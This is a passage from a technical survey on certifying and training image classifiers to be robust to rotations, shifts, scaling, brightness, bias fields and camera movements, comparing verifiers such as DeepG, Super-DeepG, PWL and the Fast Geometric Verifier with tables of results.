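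$$(1-t)\times 0.2 + t \times 0.8 = 0.2 + 0.6\,t .$$

For *t* in [0, 0.5], the exact range is [0.2, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic computes a separate range for each weight. It finds that 1 − *t* lies in [0.5, 1] and *t* in [0, 0.5], and combines them as if they were independent:

$$[\,0.5\times 0.2 + 0\times 0.8,\;\; 1\times 0.2 + 0.5\times 0.8\,] = [0.1,\ 0.6].$$

The lower end needs *t* = 0.5 for one weight and *t* = 0 for the other, which no single shift provides.

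Parameter splitting reduces the error by dividing the range of *t* into pieces and bounding each piece separately. For *t* in [0, 0.25] the same arithmetic gives [0.15, 0.4], and for *t* in [0.25, 0.5] it gives [0.3, 0.55]. Together they span [0.15, 0.55], which cuts the excess at each end from 0.1 to 0.05. Ten pieces would reduce it to 0.01. The verifier checks the pieces one at a time and certifies the image only if every check succeeds. Each check also starts from narrower intervals, here 0.25 wide instead of 0.5, so the bounds computed inside the network are tighter.

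Even exact ranges for each pixel would omit how the pixels change together. If the next pixel along is 0.4, the second pixel changes from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.4*t*, with the exact range [0.6, 0.8]. The sum of the first two pixels is 1 + 0.2*t*, which stays between 1.0 and 1.1, but for a neuron that adds them, the box gives a range of [0.8, 1.3]. Splitting the range of *t* reduces this error too, because each pixel changes little within a short piece.

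### How the pieces multiply

Halving the width of the pieces doubles their number when there is one parameter. With *d* parameters, each split into *N* pieces, the verifier has to check *N<sup>d</sup>* combinations. Ten pieces per parameter means 10 checks for a rotation, 100 for a rotation with scaling, and 1,000 for a rotation with scaling and shearing.

The settings that Yang and colleagues used on MNIST show this growth. They divided rotations of up to 30 degrees either way into 240 pieces of a quarter of a degree, and shifts of up to two pixels in both directions into 80 × 80 = 6,400 pieces. For a combination of shearing, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness, they used 16 × 64 × 16 = 16,384 pieces, even though each parameter had a very small range, with rotation limited to 2 degrees. They did not divide the contrast and brightness ranges, so these added nothing to the count. Dividing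 each of the five ranges into 240 pieces would have produced about 800 billion pieces.

Splitting therefore works well for one or two parameters but soon requires too much computation with more. A tighter enclosure needs fewer pieces for each parameter, and these reductions multiply across parameters.

### Boxes and linear bounds

The simplest enclosure is a box. Interval arithmetic goes through the coordinates, the weights and the sum, and leaves one interval per pixel, which any verifier for pixel perturbations can use. A tighter enclosure bounds each pixel by two linear functions of the parameters:

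$$\underline{a}\cdot\theta + \underline{b} \;\le\; X'_{i,j}(\theta) \;\le\; \overline{a}\cdot\theta + \overline{b} \qquad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in the piece.}$$

A box is the special case in which both slopes are zero. In the half-pixel shift, 0.2 + 0.6*t* is linear, so a linear bound is exact. Linear bounds also preserve the dependence between pixels, because every pixel's bounds are functions of the same *t*.

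DeepG computes such bounds for any chain of affine transformations with brightness and contrast. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with one pixel of an MNIST digit that turns by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees). The lower bound takes three steps:

1. **Sample and fit.** DeepG computes the pixel's value at a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that stays below all five values with the smallest average gap, 1.07 − 0.90φ.
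2. **Bound the violation.** Between the samples, or beyond the last one, the true curve may dip below this line. DeepG searches for the largest dip with a tolerance of 0.02, and places it between 0.08 and 0.10.
3. **Shift the line.** Lowering the line by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the curve at every angle.

Only the second step has to deal with infinitely many angles. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number *L* that the slope of a function never exceeds in size. Let *r*(φ) be the gap between the curve and the line. On an interval with centre *c* and width *w*, no point is further than *w*/2 from the centre, so

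$$r(\varphi) \;\ge\; r(c) - \tfrac{1}{2}L\,w .$$

One evaluation at the centre therefore bounds the gap over the whole interval. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the worst bound until the answer is within the tolerance. These splits happen within the calculation for one pixel and don't require another run of the network verifier.

Bounding the whole transformation at once, as DeepG does, can certify far more images than bounding it one operation at a time. Balunović and colleagues built a version that applies linear bounds to each addition and multiplication in turn, so the bounds grow looser along the way. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of images, this version certified 14%, and interval bounds certified none.

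The main comparison between DeepG and interval boxes uses networks trained adversarially and on randomly transformed images. The MNIST network has 9,618 neurons and the CIFAR-10 network has 45,216. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 87.8% of images and interval boxes certified 28.4%. For shifts of up to two pixels on MNIST, DeepG certified 77.0% and interval boxes certified none. These percentages are shares of the correctly classified images among 100 test images, so they are higher than certified accuracy as defined earlier.

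Training affected the results as much as the enclosure did. For the same two-pixel shifts, DeepG's bounds certified 12.0% on an ordinary MNIST network. Interval boxes certified 42.0% after the network was trained with randomly shifted images and DiffAI, a certified training method for pixel perturbations.

DeepG also worked on much larger networks, but slowly. On a residual network with 312,000 neurons and 83.8% clean accuracy, it certified 91.1% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 2 degrees, compared with 1.3% using boxes. Computing the bounds took about 25 seconds per image, and running the network verifier took another 528 seconds.

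### Several lines, and faster ones

A single straight line fits a pixel's value poorly when that value curves strongly as the angle changes. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) introduced PWL, which bounds the value with several lines at once. The lower bound is the highest of the lower lines at each angle, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. The network verifier then has to solve a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole values, which is hard for large networks.

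Super-DeepG uses single lines again and computes them faster. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, proved that the best lower line touches at least one of the sampled values. For a line through a given sample, the other samples limit the slope to an interval, and the best slope is at one end of it. Super-DeepG therefore tries every sample and keeps the best line, without solving a linear program. It also replaces DeepG's step-by-step search with a fixed grid fine enough to guarantee the same tolerance. A graphics processor can then handle all pixels at once.

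The table shows results for rotations, as shares of all the first 100 test images. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks come from Balunović and colleagues. The Tiny-ImageNet network comes from the 2024 verification competition and was not trained against rotations. "Boxes with IBP" is the Fast Geometric Verifier, which Yang and colleagues built for use in training.

| Network (clean accuracy) and rotation | Method | Pieces | Certified (%) | Seconds per image |
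|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (98%), ±30° | Super-DeepG (2026) | 60 | 98 | 0.40 |
| | DeepG (2019) | 60 | 98 | 210.72 |
| | PWL (2024) | 10 | 91 | 28.3 |
| | Boxes with IBP (2022) | 24,000 | 70 | 2.81 |
| CIFAR-10 (74%), ±10° | Super-DeepG (2026) | 20 | 65 | 1.90 |
| | DeepG (2019) | 20 | 65 | 2,389.70 |
| | Boxes with IBP (2022) | 1,000,000 | 23 | 44.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (59%), ±5° | Super-DeepG (2026) | 500 | 18 | 3.73 |
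| | Boxes with IBP (2022) | 50,000 | 10 | 10–11 |

The 65% for CIFAR-10 agrees with the 87.8% from 2019, because the network classifies 74 images correctly and 65 is 87.8% of 74. The speed-up is partly due to hardware, since Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. They took PWL's time from its own paper. Super-DeepG's CIFAR-10 time is for ten sampled angles per piece. With 1,000 samples, the number used for DeepG, Super-DeepG took 7.58 seconds and certified the same 65%.

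PWL's bounds are tighter than Super-DeepG's for pieces of equal width. With 6-degree pieces on MNIST, PWL certified 91% and Super-DeepG 86%. But Super-DeepG is fast enough to use 1-degree pieces, and with those it certified every correctly classified image.

Splitting helped boxes much less on these networks. On CIFAR-10, making the pieces a tenth as wide as those in the table raised the time to 443 seconds and left the score at 23%. In exact arithmetic, small enough pieces would certify every robust image, so rounding may be the obstacle. A piece two millionths of a degree wide moves every point of a CIFAR-10 image by less than a millionth of a pixel, which is about the limit of the single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use. Boxes do far better on networks trained for them. On one such CIFAR-10 network, which Yang and colleagues trained, Super-DeepG and the Fast Geometric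 Verifier both certified about 63% in roughly a second per image.

On Tiny-ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified fewer than a third of the 59 correctly classified images for 5-degree rotations, and 48 of them for shearing of up to 2%.

### Layers placed before the network

A few neural-network layers can compute some variations exactly, so these variations don't need an enclosure of the image. For an image *x*, the layers map the variation's parameters θ to the altered image *g<sub>x</sub>*(θ). Placing them in front of the classifier *f* gives a longer network, *f*(*g<sub>x</sub>*(θ)), whose only input is θ. The verifier then works on an ordinary box with one or two dimensions instead of thousands.

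Semantify-NN, the system of Mohapatra and colleagues, builds such layers from ReLUs. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 takes two of them:

$$\min(1, \max(0, z)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1).$$

With *z* = (1 + *c*)*v* + *b* for each pixel value *v*, this reproduces the formula for contrast and brightness exactly. Hue works in a similar way. On a colour wheel numbered from 0 to 6, the red component at position *h* stays at full strength up to 1, falls to zero at 2, stays there until 4 and is back at full strength from 5. Four ReLUs draw that shape:

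$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-5).$$

Mohapatra and colleagues tested five fully connected and convolutional architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of German traffic signs. Splitting the parameter range increased the size of the certified changes by another 100–300%. Rotation fits this scheme less well because sines, cosines and products of weights are not piecewise linear. Cohen and colleagues point out that Semantify-NN bounds these operations one by one, which makes the resulting bounds loose.

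Bias fields are smooth changes of intensity across an image, such as uneven lighting or the shading that imperfect magnets cause in MRI scans. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, define them with two polynomials in the pixel's position. One polynomial multiplies the image and the other adds to it. For a one-dimensional image with *n* values, the altered value at position *i* is

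$$x'_i = x_i \sum_{t=0}^{k} a^{\text{mul}}_t \Bigl(\frac{i}{n}\Bigr)^t + \sum_{t=0}^{k} a^{\text{add}}_t \Bigl(\frac{i}{n}\Bigr)^t .$$

For a fixed image, this is linear in the coefficients *a*, so a single linear layer computes it exactly. Keeping only the *t* = 0 terms leaves contrast and brightness changes, without the clipping. In two dimensions, a third-order field has 16 coefficients in each polynomial.

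This encoding has scaled to large networks. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) describes VeriNetBF, a tool that can analyse networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or MRI scans, with up to 6.5 million ReLUs. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* included a bias-field benchmark in which 16 coefficients feed into a CIFAR-10 network with eight convolutional layers. Each coefficient could vary by up to 0.06, and the verifiers had five minutes per image.

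Extra layers help only if the verifier tracks the parameters. Henriksen and Lomuscio proved that plain IBP gains nothing from them for brightness. If every pixel rises or falls by the same amount *b*, with *b* between −λ and λ, IBP first computes the interval from *v* − λ to *v* + λ for each pixel value *v*, which is exactly the pixel box with ε = λ. Suppose a neuron subtracts a pixel of 0.2 from one of 0.8 while *b* ranges over ±0.1. The difference is always 0.6 because *b* cancels, but IBP gives [0.4, 0.8]. CROWN traces its bounds back to *b* and gets 0.6.

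The two approaches can also be combined. Super-DeepG packages its linear bounds as a custom first layer for auto_LiRPA, a verification library, and CROWN or CROWN-IBP then computes bounds through the remaining layers.

### Camera movements

Rotating an image describes a camera that rolls about its line of sight. A camera that turns sideways or moves forward changes the perspective, which no affine transformation can reproduce. If the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway, a homography relates the views before and after the movement. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended PWL to this case.

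A homography is a 3-by-3 matrix *M* that sends a point (*u*<sub>0</sub>, *v*<sub>0</sub>) in the first view to a point (*u*, *v*) in the second:

$$u = \frac{M_{11}u_0 + M_{12}v_0 + M_{13}}{M_{31}u_0 + M_{32}v_0 + M_{33}}, \qquad v = \frac{M_{21}u_0 + M_{22}v_0 + M_{23}}{M_{31}u_0 + M_{32}v_0 + M_{33}} .$$

For an affine transformation the denominator is 1. In general it varies across the image and accounts for depth. The matrix follows from the camera's movement:

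$$M = K\Bigl(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\tau\, n^{\top}\Bigr)K^{-1},$$

where *R* is the camera's rotation, τ its displacement, *n* the direction perpendicular to the flat surface, *d* the distance to that surface, and *K* a matrix that holds the focal length and the image centre. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column *u* takes its value from column

$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi},$$

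where *f* is now the focal length in pixels and *x<sub>c</sub>* the central column. With a focal length of 50 pixels, a turn of 5 degrees moves the central column by 4.4 pixels and a column 16 pixels to its right by 5.0.

At certain critical angles, the denominator reaches zero and *u*<sub>0</sub> goes to infinity, so no Lipschitz constant exists there. Durand and colleagues derived these angles and found that they all lie between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the ranges they tested. Within those ranges, they obtained exact formulas for the steepest slope of the coordinates, and PWL's procedure then works as before. Their version also computed the bounds faster. For ordinary rotations of up to 5 degrees on CIFAR-10, it took 98.7 seconds, compared with 910.3 seconds for PWL.

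The table gives the share of images certified over the whole range of each movement, for networks from the verification competitions tested on 100 images per dataset. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Camera movement | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | GTSRB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down), 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (sideways turn), 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
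| Forward, 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

In this model, roll rotates the image and sideways movement shears it. The networks did best on these two, and Durand and colleagues suggest that common training augmentations already include such changes.

The low scores reflect limits of the verification as well as the networks' fragility. The verifier, VENUS, is complete only for the set between the piecewise-linear bounds, so it can reject an image because of a picture in that set that no camera movement would produce. On the traffic signs, 178 checks also timed out. Each score comes from one check of the full range, without parameter splitting. On MNIST, the certified share for a sideways turn falls from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. Splitting usually reduces this kind of decline, but it would take a lot of computing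 time here, because the CIFAR-10 bounds alone took 1,858.6 seconds to compute.

Durand, of the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, and colleagues also tried the method on a network that reports whether a runway is visible during a landing approach. The network had no robustness training. They certified 16% of the test images for camera displacements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

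## Certified training for rotation, scaling and brightness

A certified loss needs bounds for every training image in every pass through the data. DeepG, the most precise verifier for rotations in 2022, took 78 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image against rotations of up to 10 degrees. At that speed, one pass through the 50,000 training images would take 45 days.

Yang and colleagues got around this with Certified Geometric Training (CGT), presented at ICLR 2023. It was the first method to train networks for deterministic certificates against rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing, contrast and brightness. At each training step, CGT's loss uses bounds over only a small part of the range of variations, and its verifier can compute those bounds for a whole batch of images in a few milliseconds.

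### A loss for one piece at a time

Suppose the verifier cuts the parameter range Θ into pieces Θ₁, …, Θ<sub>K</sub>. Let $\underline{m}[\Theta_k]$ be the lower bounds that IBP gives for the margins over all images whose parameters lie in piece *k*. The loss that Yang and colleagues would ideally use is

$$L_{\text{ideal}} = \kappa\, L(m(x)) + \frac{1-\kappa}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\underline{m}[\Theta_k]) .$$

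As in IBP training for pixel perturbations, κ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Unlike that training, the loss here includes a sum over *K* pieces, so computation time grows in proportion to *K*. For 10-degree rotations on CIFAR-10, the pieces used in training are 0.001 degrees wide, so *K* is 20,000. Bounding all of them would lengthen a pass through the data from six seconds to more than a day.

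CGT therefore samples. For each batch it draws one parameter value θ at random from Θ, with every value equally likely, and bounds only the small interval around it:

$$L_{\text{CGT}} = \kappa\, L\bigl(m(P(x,\theta))\bigr) + (1-\kappa)\, L\bigl(\underline{m}[\theta-\nu,\ \theta+\nu]\bigr).$$

The number ν sets how far the interval extends on each side of θ. With several parameters, each has its own ν. The first term now measures the loss on the transformed image *P*(*x*, θ) instead of the original, which amounts to ordinary training on randomly rotated or scaled images.

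Over many batches, the second term averages out to roughly the sum in the ideal loss. But on CIFAR-10, only 90 of the 120 passes use the certified term, and each bounds at most 0.001 degrees of an image's 20-degree range, so training covers less than half a percent of the rotations of any one image. CGT relies on the network generalising to the other angles, both from these and from the angles sampled for other images.

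Even the ideal loss would control only the average over the pieces. If an image has 100 pieces, 99 with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 3, the average is only 0.13, but the image can't be certified because one piece fails. The IBP loss for a pixel box avoids this problem because it is an upper bound on the worst loss anywhere in the box.

None of this weakens the final certificate. After training, the verifier cuts the whole of Θ into pieces that leave no gaps, and certifies the image only if

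$$\min_{i \neq y}\ \underline{m}_i[\Theta_k] > 0 \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

If training has missed a range of angles, the verifier rejects the image, which lowers certified accuracy but never produces a false certificate. SABR works on the same principle for pixel perturbations.

### Choosing the width

If ν is too small, the network learns little about robustness. If it is too large, the IBP bounds become loose and the loss punishes outputs that no rotation produces. Yang and colleagues choose ν by translating it into pixel values:

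1. Start with a trial value of ν and draw ten random values of θ.
2. Compute the pixel intervals for every training image at each θ, and note the widest interval in each image.
3. Average these widest intervals. If the average exceeds the ε that pixel training commonly uses, which is 0.2 to 0.4 on MNIST and 4/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, reduce ν and repeat.

This takes less than a minute and requires no training. They then train a network with the chosen ν, check it on a held-out fifth of the training images, and reduce ν again if the results are poor.

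The final widths differ greatly between families. The widest pixel interval averages 0.234 for MNIST rotations, in line with the rule, but only 0.00085 for CIFAR-10 rotations, about a fifth of one step on the 256-step brightness scale. The CIFAR-10 network therefore trains on very thin slices of the family.

The intervals are just as uneven within an image. The average interval for an MNIST rotation is 0.019 wide, a twelfth of the widest, because turning a digit leaves most of its black background unchanged. When Yang and colleagues trained networks with pixel boxes of uniform width around transformed images, the networks had lower clean and certified accuracy than those trained with CGT.

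### The Fast Geometric Verifier

To enclose a set of rotated images, a verifier has to work out which old pixels each new pixel blends, and with what weights. The answer differs from pixel to pixel, so earlier programs worked through the pixels one after another on an ordinary processor. The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) does the calculation for all pixels at once on a graphics card:

1. **Inverse coordinates.** FGV applies the inverse transformation to the position of every new pixel. Because the parameters are intervals, each position becomes a small rectangle in the original image.
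2. **Interpolation grid.** For every pair of a new pixel and an old pixel, it computes an interval for the blending weight. Most of these weights are zero, but giving every pair the same treatment is what allows the graphics card to process them together.
3. **Sparse storage.** It discards the zeros. For each remaining weight it stores the interval and the row and column of the old pixel, and for each new pixel it stores the number of weights that belong to it.
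4. **Interpolation.** It multiplies the stored weights by the pixel values of the actual images, then uses the stored counts to add up the products that belong to the same new pixel.

Yang and colleagues work through an example with a 3-by-3 image and a scaling of up to 2% either way. The top left pixel has coordinates (−1, 1). After the inverse scaling, its position lies between −1.02 and −0.98 horizontally and between 0.98 and 1.02 vertically. The weight on the old top left pixel is therefore in [0.96, 1], the weights on its two direct neighbours are in [0, 0.02], and the weight on the diagonal neighbour is in [0, 0.0004]. With old values of 0.55, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49, the new value lies between

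$$0.96 \times 0.55 \approx 0.53 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.55 + 0.02 \times 0.50 + 0.02 \times 0.53 + 0.0004 \times 0.49 \approx 0.57 .$$

The true maximum is 0.55, which occurs with no scaling. The interval is too wide because its upper end uses the largest value of every weight. Those values sum to 1.04, but the weights in a real scaling never sum to more than 1. FGV uses this looser interval because it is faster to compute, and reduces the looseness by using very narrow pieces.

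In the example, 56 of the 81 pairs of pixels have zero weight. The grid is far sparser for larger images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives a grid of 614,656 entries. A new pixel usually blends only about four old ones, so about 99.5% of the entries are zero. Yang and colleagues say that more than 99% are typically zero.

The first three steps depend only on the transformation and the image size, so FGV does them once per batch and reuses the grid for every image and colour channel. CGT draws a single θ per batch, which allows this reuse. Contrast and brightness need no grid, since interval arithmetic on each pixel is enough.

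A program can fill the areas beyond the edge with something other than black, such as repeated border pixels, by padding the image before the calculation and cropping it afterwards.

For a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, FGV computed the rotation intervals in 0.0026 seconds, and IBP took another 0.0043 seconds to propagate them through the network. The earlier interval method from Semantify-NN took 22.81 seconds just to compute the intervals. FGV was still 200 times faster than that method on a CPU processing one image at a time, so only part of the speedup comes from the GPU. A full pass of CGT over CIFAR-10 took 6.06 seconds, compared with 5.13 seconds for training on randomly rotated images without bounds.

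### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Training begins with 15 ordinary passes on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. Then κ falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 while ν rises from zero to its final value. Yang and colleagues compared the resulting CGT networks with networks of the same architecture trained adversarially on randomly transformed images. They used FGV to certify the CGT networks and DeepG to certify the others.

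| Dataset and variation family | CGT with FGV: clean / certified (%) | Adversarial training with DeepG: clean / certified (%) | Pieces checked by FGV | Seconds per image: FGV / DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation ±30° | 99.1 / 94.2 | 99.1 / 86.0 | 240 | 0.00045 / 19.12 |
| MNIST: shifts of ±2 pixels in both directions | 99.2 / 89.8 | 99.1 / 77.0 | 6,400 | 0.0090 / 367.82 |
| MNIST: scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.1 / 92.6 | 99.3 / 34.0 | 3,200 | 0.0048 / 155.24 |
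| MNIST: shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 99.1 / 96.3 | 99.2 / 72.0 | 16,384 | 0.024 / 71.72 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±10° | 80.5 / 63.2 | 71.2 / 65.0 | 100,000 | 0.465 / 78.18 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 70.1 / 51.0 | 68.5 / 39.0 | 64,000 | 0.263 / 18.92 |
| CIFAR-10: scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 71.3 / 42.3 | 73.2 / 43.0 | 640,000 | 2.725 / 163.26 |

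DeepG's certified scores come from 100 test images, because it was too slow for more, while CGT's come from all 10,000. A score of 65% on 100 images has a margin of error of about nine points. Those 100 images also seem easier than average. On them, CGT certified 65% for the 10-degree rotation, the same as DeepG, and 49% for the last family in the table, six points more than DeepG.

CGT's lead on MNIST rotations did not hold up when Cohen and colleagues retested the adversarially trained network. DeepG certified the same 86% with pieces 6 degrees wide but 98% with pieces 1 degree wide, so the lower score was due to the coarse splitting rather than the network. DeepG's low scores on the MNIST combinations may have the same cause, but Cohen and colleagues did not retest those.

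Speed is CGT's clearer advantage on MNIST. Super-DeepG, the fast successor to DeepG, took 0.40 seconds per image to reach that 98%. On the same graphics card, FGV certified 94.2% for the CGT network in 0.002 seconds per image.

For rotations on CIFAR-10, the CGT network has about the same certified accuracy as the adversarially trained network but higher accuracy on unmodified images (80.5% versus 71.2%). A likely reason is that the adversarially trained network, unlike the CGT network, also had to withstand pixel perturbations.

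That gain depends on a very large number of checks. FGV cuts the 20-degree range into 100,000 pieces, each 0.0002 degrees wide, and spends less than five microseconds on each. Cohen and colleagues found that Super-DeepG, which has tighter bounds, still needed 1,600 pieces of 0.0125 degrees to match FGV's score on this network. On the adversarially trained network, 20 pieces were enough for 65%. The CGT network is easy to certify with fast interval bounds on tiny pieces, but bounds over wider pieces work poorly on it, possibly because CGT trained it only on pieces 0.001 degrees wide.

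The other two CIFAR-10 families cover much smaller rotations, but the networks trained for them have about ten points lower clean accuracy. Each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces, so the pieces have to be wider. In training, the widest pixel intervals average 0.028 for rotation combined with shearing, 33 times the average for rotation alone. Clean accuracy appears to depend more on the width of the pieces than on the range the family covers.

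FGV certifies almost no images when a network is trained without bounds in the loss. A CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained on randomly rotated images had 83.7% clean accuracy, but FGV certified just 0.04% of the test images.

The experiments barely test brightness, which appears only in combinations and with a range of at most ±0.01. A change of 0.001 is a quarter of one step on the brightness scale. Larger changes would be a problem for CGT because its intervals let each pixel brighten or darken independently, while a real brightness shift changes all pixels together. The only remedy within CGT is to split the brightness range into pieces too, which multiplies the number of checks.

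### Tiny-ImageNet

CGT was the first deterministic method to certify geometric changes on images larger than CIFAR-10's. Yang and colleagues trained two kinds of network on Tiny-ImageNet, the seven-layer CNN7 and a WideResNet, which is larger and has shortcut connections between layers. The WideResNet needed four graphics cards. FGV checked 2,000 pieces for shearing and scaling and 10,000 for rotation. For most of these networks, certification took well under half a second per image.

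The last two columns of the table give Cohen and colleagues' results for the 2024 competition network, which had no geometric training. The results cover 100 test images, and each score is the best among several piece widths.

| Variation family | CGT, CNN7: clean / certified (%) | CGT, WideResNet: clean / certified (%) | No geometric training, FGV: clean / certified (%) | No geometric training, Super-DeepG: clean / certified (%) |
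|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shearing ±2% | 27.3 / 18.7 | 35.5 / 25.7 | 59 / 47 | 59 / 48 |
| Scaling ±2% | 26.1 / 15.2 | 33.1 / 21.3 | 59 / 35 | 59 / 36 |
| Rotation ±5° | 26.0 / 13.1 | 32.2 / 17.4 | 59 / 10 | 59 / 18 |

The network without geometric training has far higher certified accuracy than the WideResNet for shearing and scaling, even with CGT's own verifier. For rotation, the two networks have about the same certified accuracy when verified with Super-DeepG. Sampling error could explain the small differences for rotation, but not the gaps of 20 points or more.

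The networks differ in architecture and in the rest of their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometric training. It does show that low clean accuracy limits CGT on this dataset. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and CGT's networks misclassify about two thirds to three quarters of the unmodified images. The competition network has a clean accuracy of 59%, so it can fail many checks and still have higher certified accuracy.

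CGT still has an advantage in certification time. FGV needed 40,000 pieces and about nine seconds per image to certify 47% of images for shearing on the competition network. Certifying the CGT-trained CNN7 took 0.06 seconds per image in Yang and colleagues' own test.

### Predicting a steering angle

Yang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a steering angle from a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels. The data come from recordings by a car's camera, which the online education company Udacity released for a self-driving project. The variations are rotations of the image by up to 2 degrees in either direction.

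Because a steering angle has no correct class to certify, the verifier computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's output. It computes a range for each of the 4,000 pieces and reports the smallest range that contains all of them. A good network has a narrow range close to the angle *y* that the human driver chose.

The loss for this task works on both ends of the range. If $\underline{f}$ and $\overline{f}$ are the lowest and highest outputs that the bounds allow for the sampled piece, then

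$$L_{\text{steer}} = \kappa \bigl(f(P(x,\theta)) - y\bigr)^2 + (1-\kappa)\, \frac{(\underline{f} - y)^2 + (\overline{f} - y)^2}{2} .$$

Let the interval have centre *c* and radius *r*. The fraction on the right is then equal to

$$(c - y)^2 + r^2 ,$$

so the loss penalises an interval for being in the wrong place and, separately, for being wide. Suppose the driver steered at 10 degrees and the bounds run from 7 to 15. The centre is 11 and the radius 4, which gives 1 + 16 = 17. Most of the loss comes from the width, and training will mainly try to narrow the interval.

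The table compares CGT with ordinary training on rotated images and with the same training plus dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step to prevent overfitting. All errors are averages over the test images. The certified error is the error at the worse end of the certified range.

| Training | Error on unmodified images | Certified error | Width of certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
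| Ordinary | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| With dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

A range of 180 degrees is uninformative because it allows any angle from −90 to 90. IBP bounds are useless on nearly all networks trained without them, so the ordinary network's true response to a slight camera tilt may be quite mild despite this range. With CGT, the range is narrow enough to be informative, and the certified error is mostly the network's ordinary error. Adding half the range's width, 2.7 degrees, to the ordinary error of 5.36 degrees gives almost exactly the certified error.

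Yang and colleagues saw a trade-off between certified robustness and performance on the classification tasks, but here CGT improved on ordinary training in both, with an error of 5.36 degrees instead of 6.07. They attribute this to reduced overfitting. The large gain from dropout shows that the ordinary network fits its training images too closely, and they argue that the interval bounds act as a regulariser, which discourages this. The *r*² term makes their explanation plausible, because it penalises any network whose output changes a lot when the pixels change slightly. However, dropout alone gave a lower error than CGT, so certified training is not the best way to reduce overfitting if accuracy is the only aim.

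The test uses single frames and rotates them around the camera's line of sight. Each certificate bounds the steering command for one frame. It does not cover the car's path over many frames, where small errors can add up.

### Work since 2023

Research on rotation and scaling has since concentrated on verification. Examples are Super-DeepG and PWL, the 2024 method that bounds each pixel with several lines. The PWL paper, *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, mentions CGT as a way to train networks that are easier to verify, but addresses the harder case of networks trained in any way.

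*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) describes training a network on two kinds of pixel perturbation at once: the usual box, which limits the change to each pixel, and the l2 ball, which limits the overall length of the change. Rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing, contrast and brightness are used only in the final tests. The idea is that robustness to several pixel sets may carry over to geometric changes, so that developers would not have to train for each family separately.

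No newer deterministic training loss for rotation or scaling seems to have appeared by late 2026. CGT uses the plain IBP loss of 2018, with geometric intervals in place of the pixel box. Yang and colleagues note that CROWN-IBP could use the same intervals, and that their losses would work for any change whose effect on each pixel can be enclosed in an interval, including blur and colour shifts.

CGT could borrow from later pixel methods that combine attacks with IBP, such as SABR. Both CGT and SABR bound a small region inside a larger set, but CGT places that region at a random angle, while SABR places it where an attack has found a high loss. A useful attack for rotations takes little compute. Engstrom and colleagues made their network misclassify most images by trying ten random combinations of angle and shift for each. CGT could try ten angles for each image and bound the piece around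 the worst one, though it would need a separate interpolation grid for each angle it selects.

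## Certified training for blur, camera movement and word substitution

Certified Geometric Training bounds only a small range of rotations at each step, because a rotating image follows a curve in pixel space that interval bounds enclose only loosely. Other semantic variations have different shapes. An increasingly blurred image can follow a straight line, which a verifier handles easily. The views from a displaced camera depend on the depth of the scene, so no formula can compute them from one image. Word substitutions produce a set of separate points, with no continuous path between them.

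### Blur as one linear layer

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights form a small grid called a kernel, and sliding the kernel over the image is called a convolution. A camera that shakes sideways during the exposure produces a blur close to that of a kernel with equal weights along a horizontal line. The identity kernel has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, so it leaves the image unchanged.

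To give the blur an adjustable strength *t* between 0 and 1, mix the identity kernel *I* with a blur kernel *B*:

$$K(t) = (1-t)\,I + t\,B .$$

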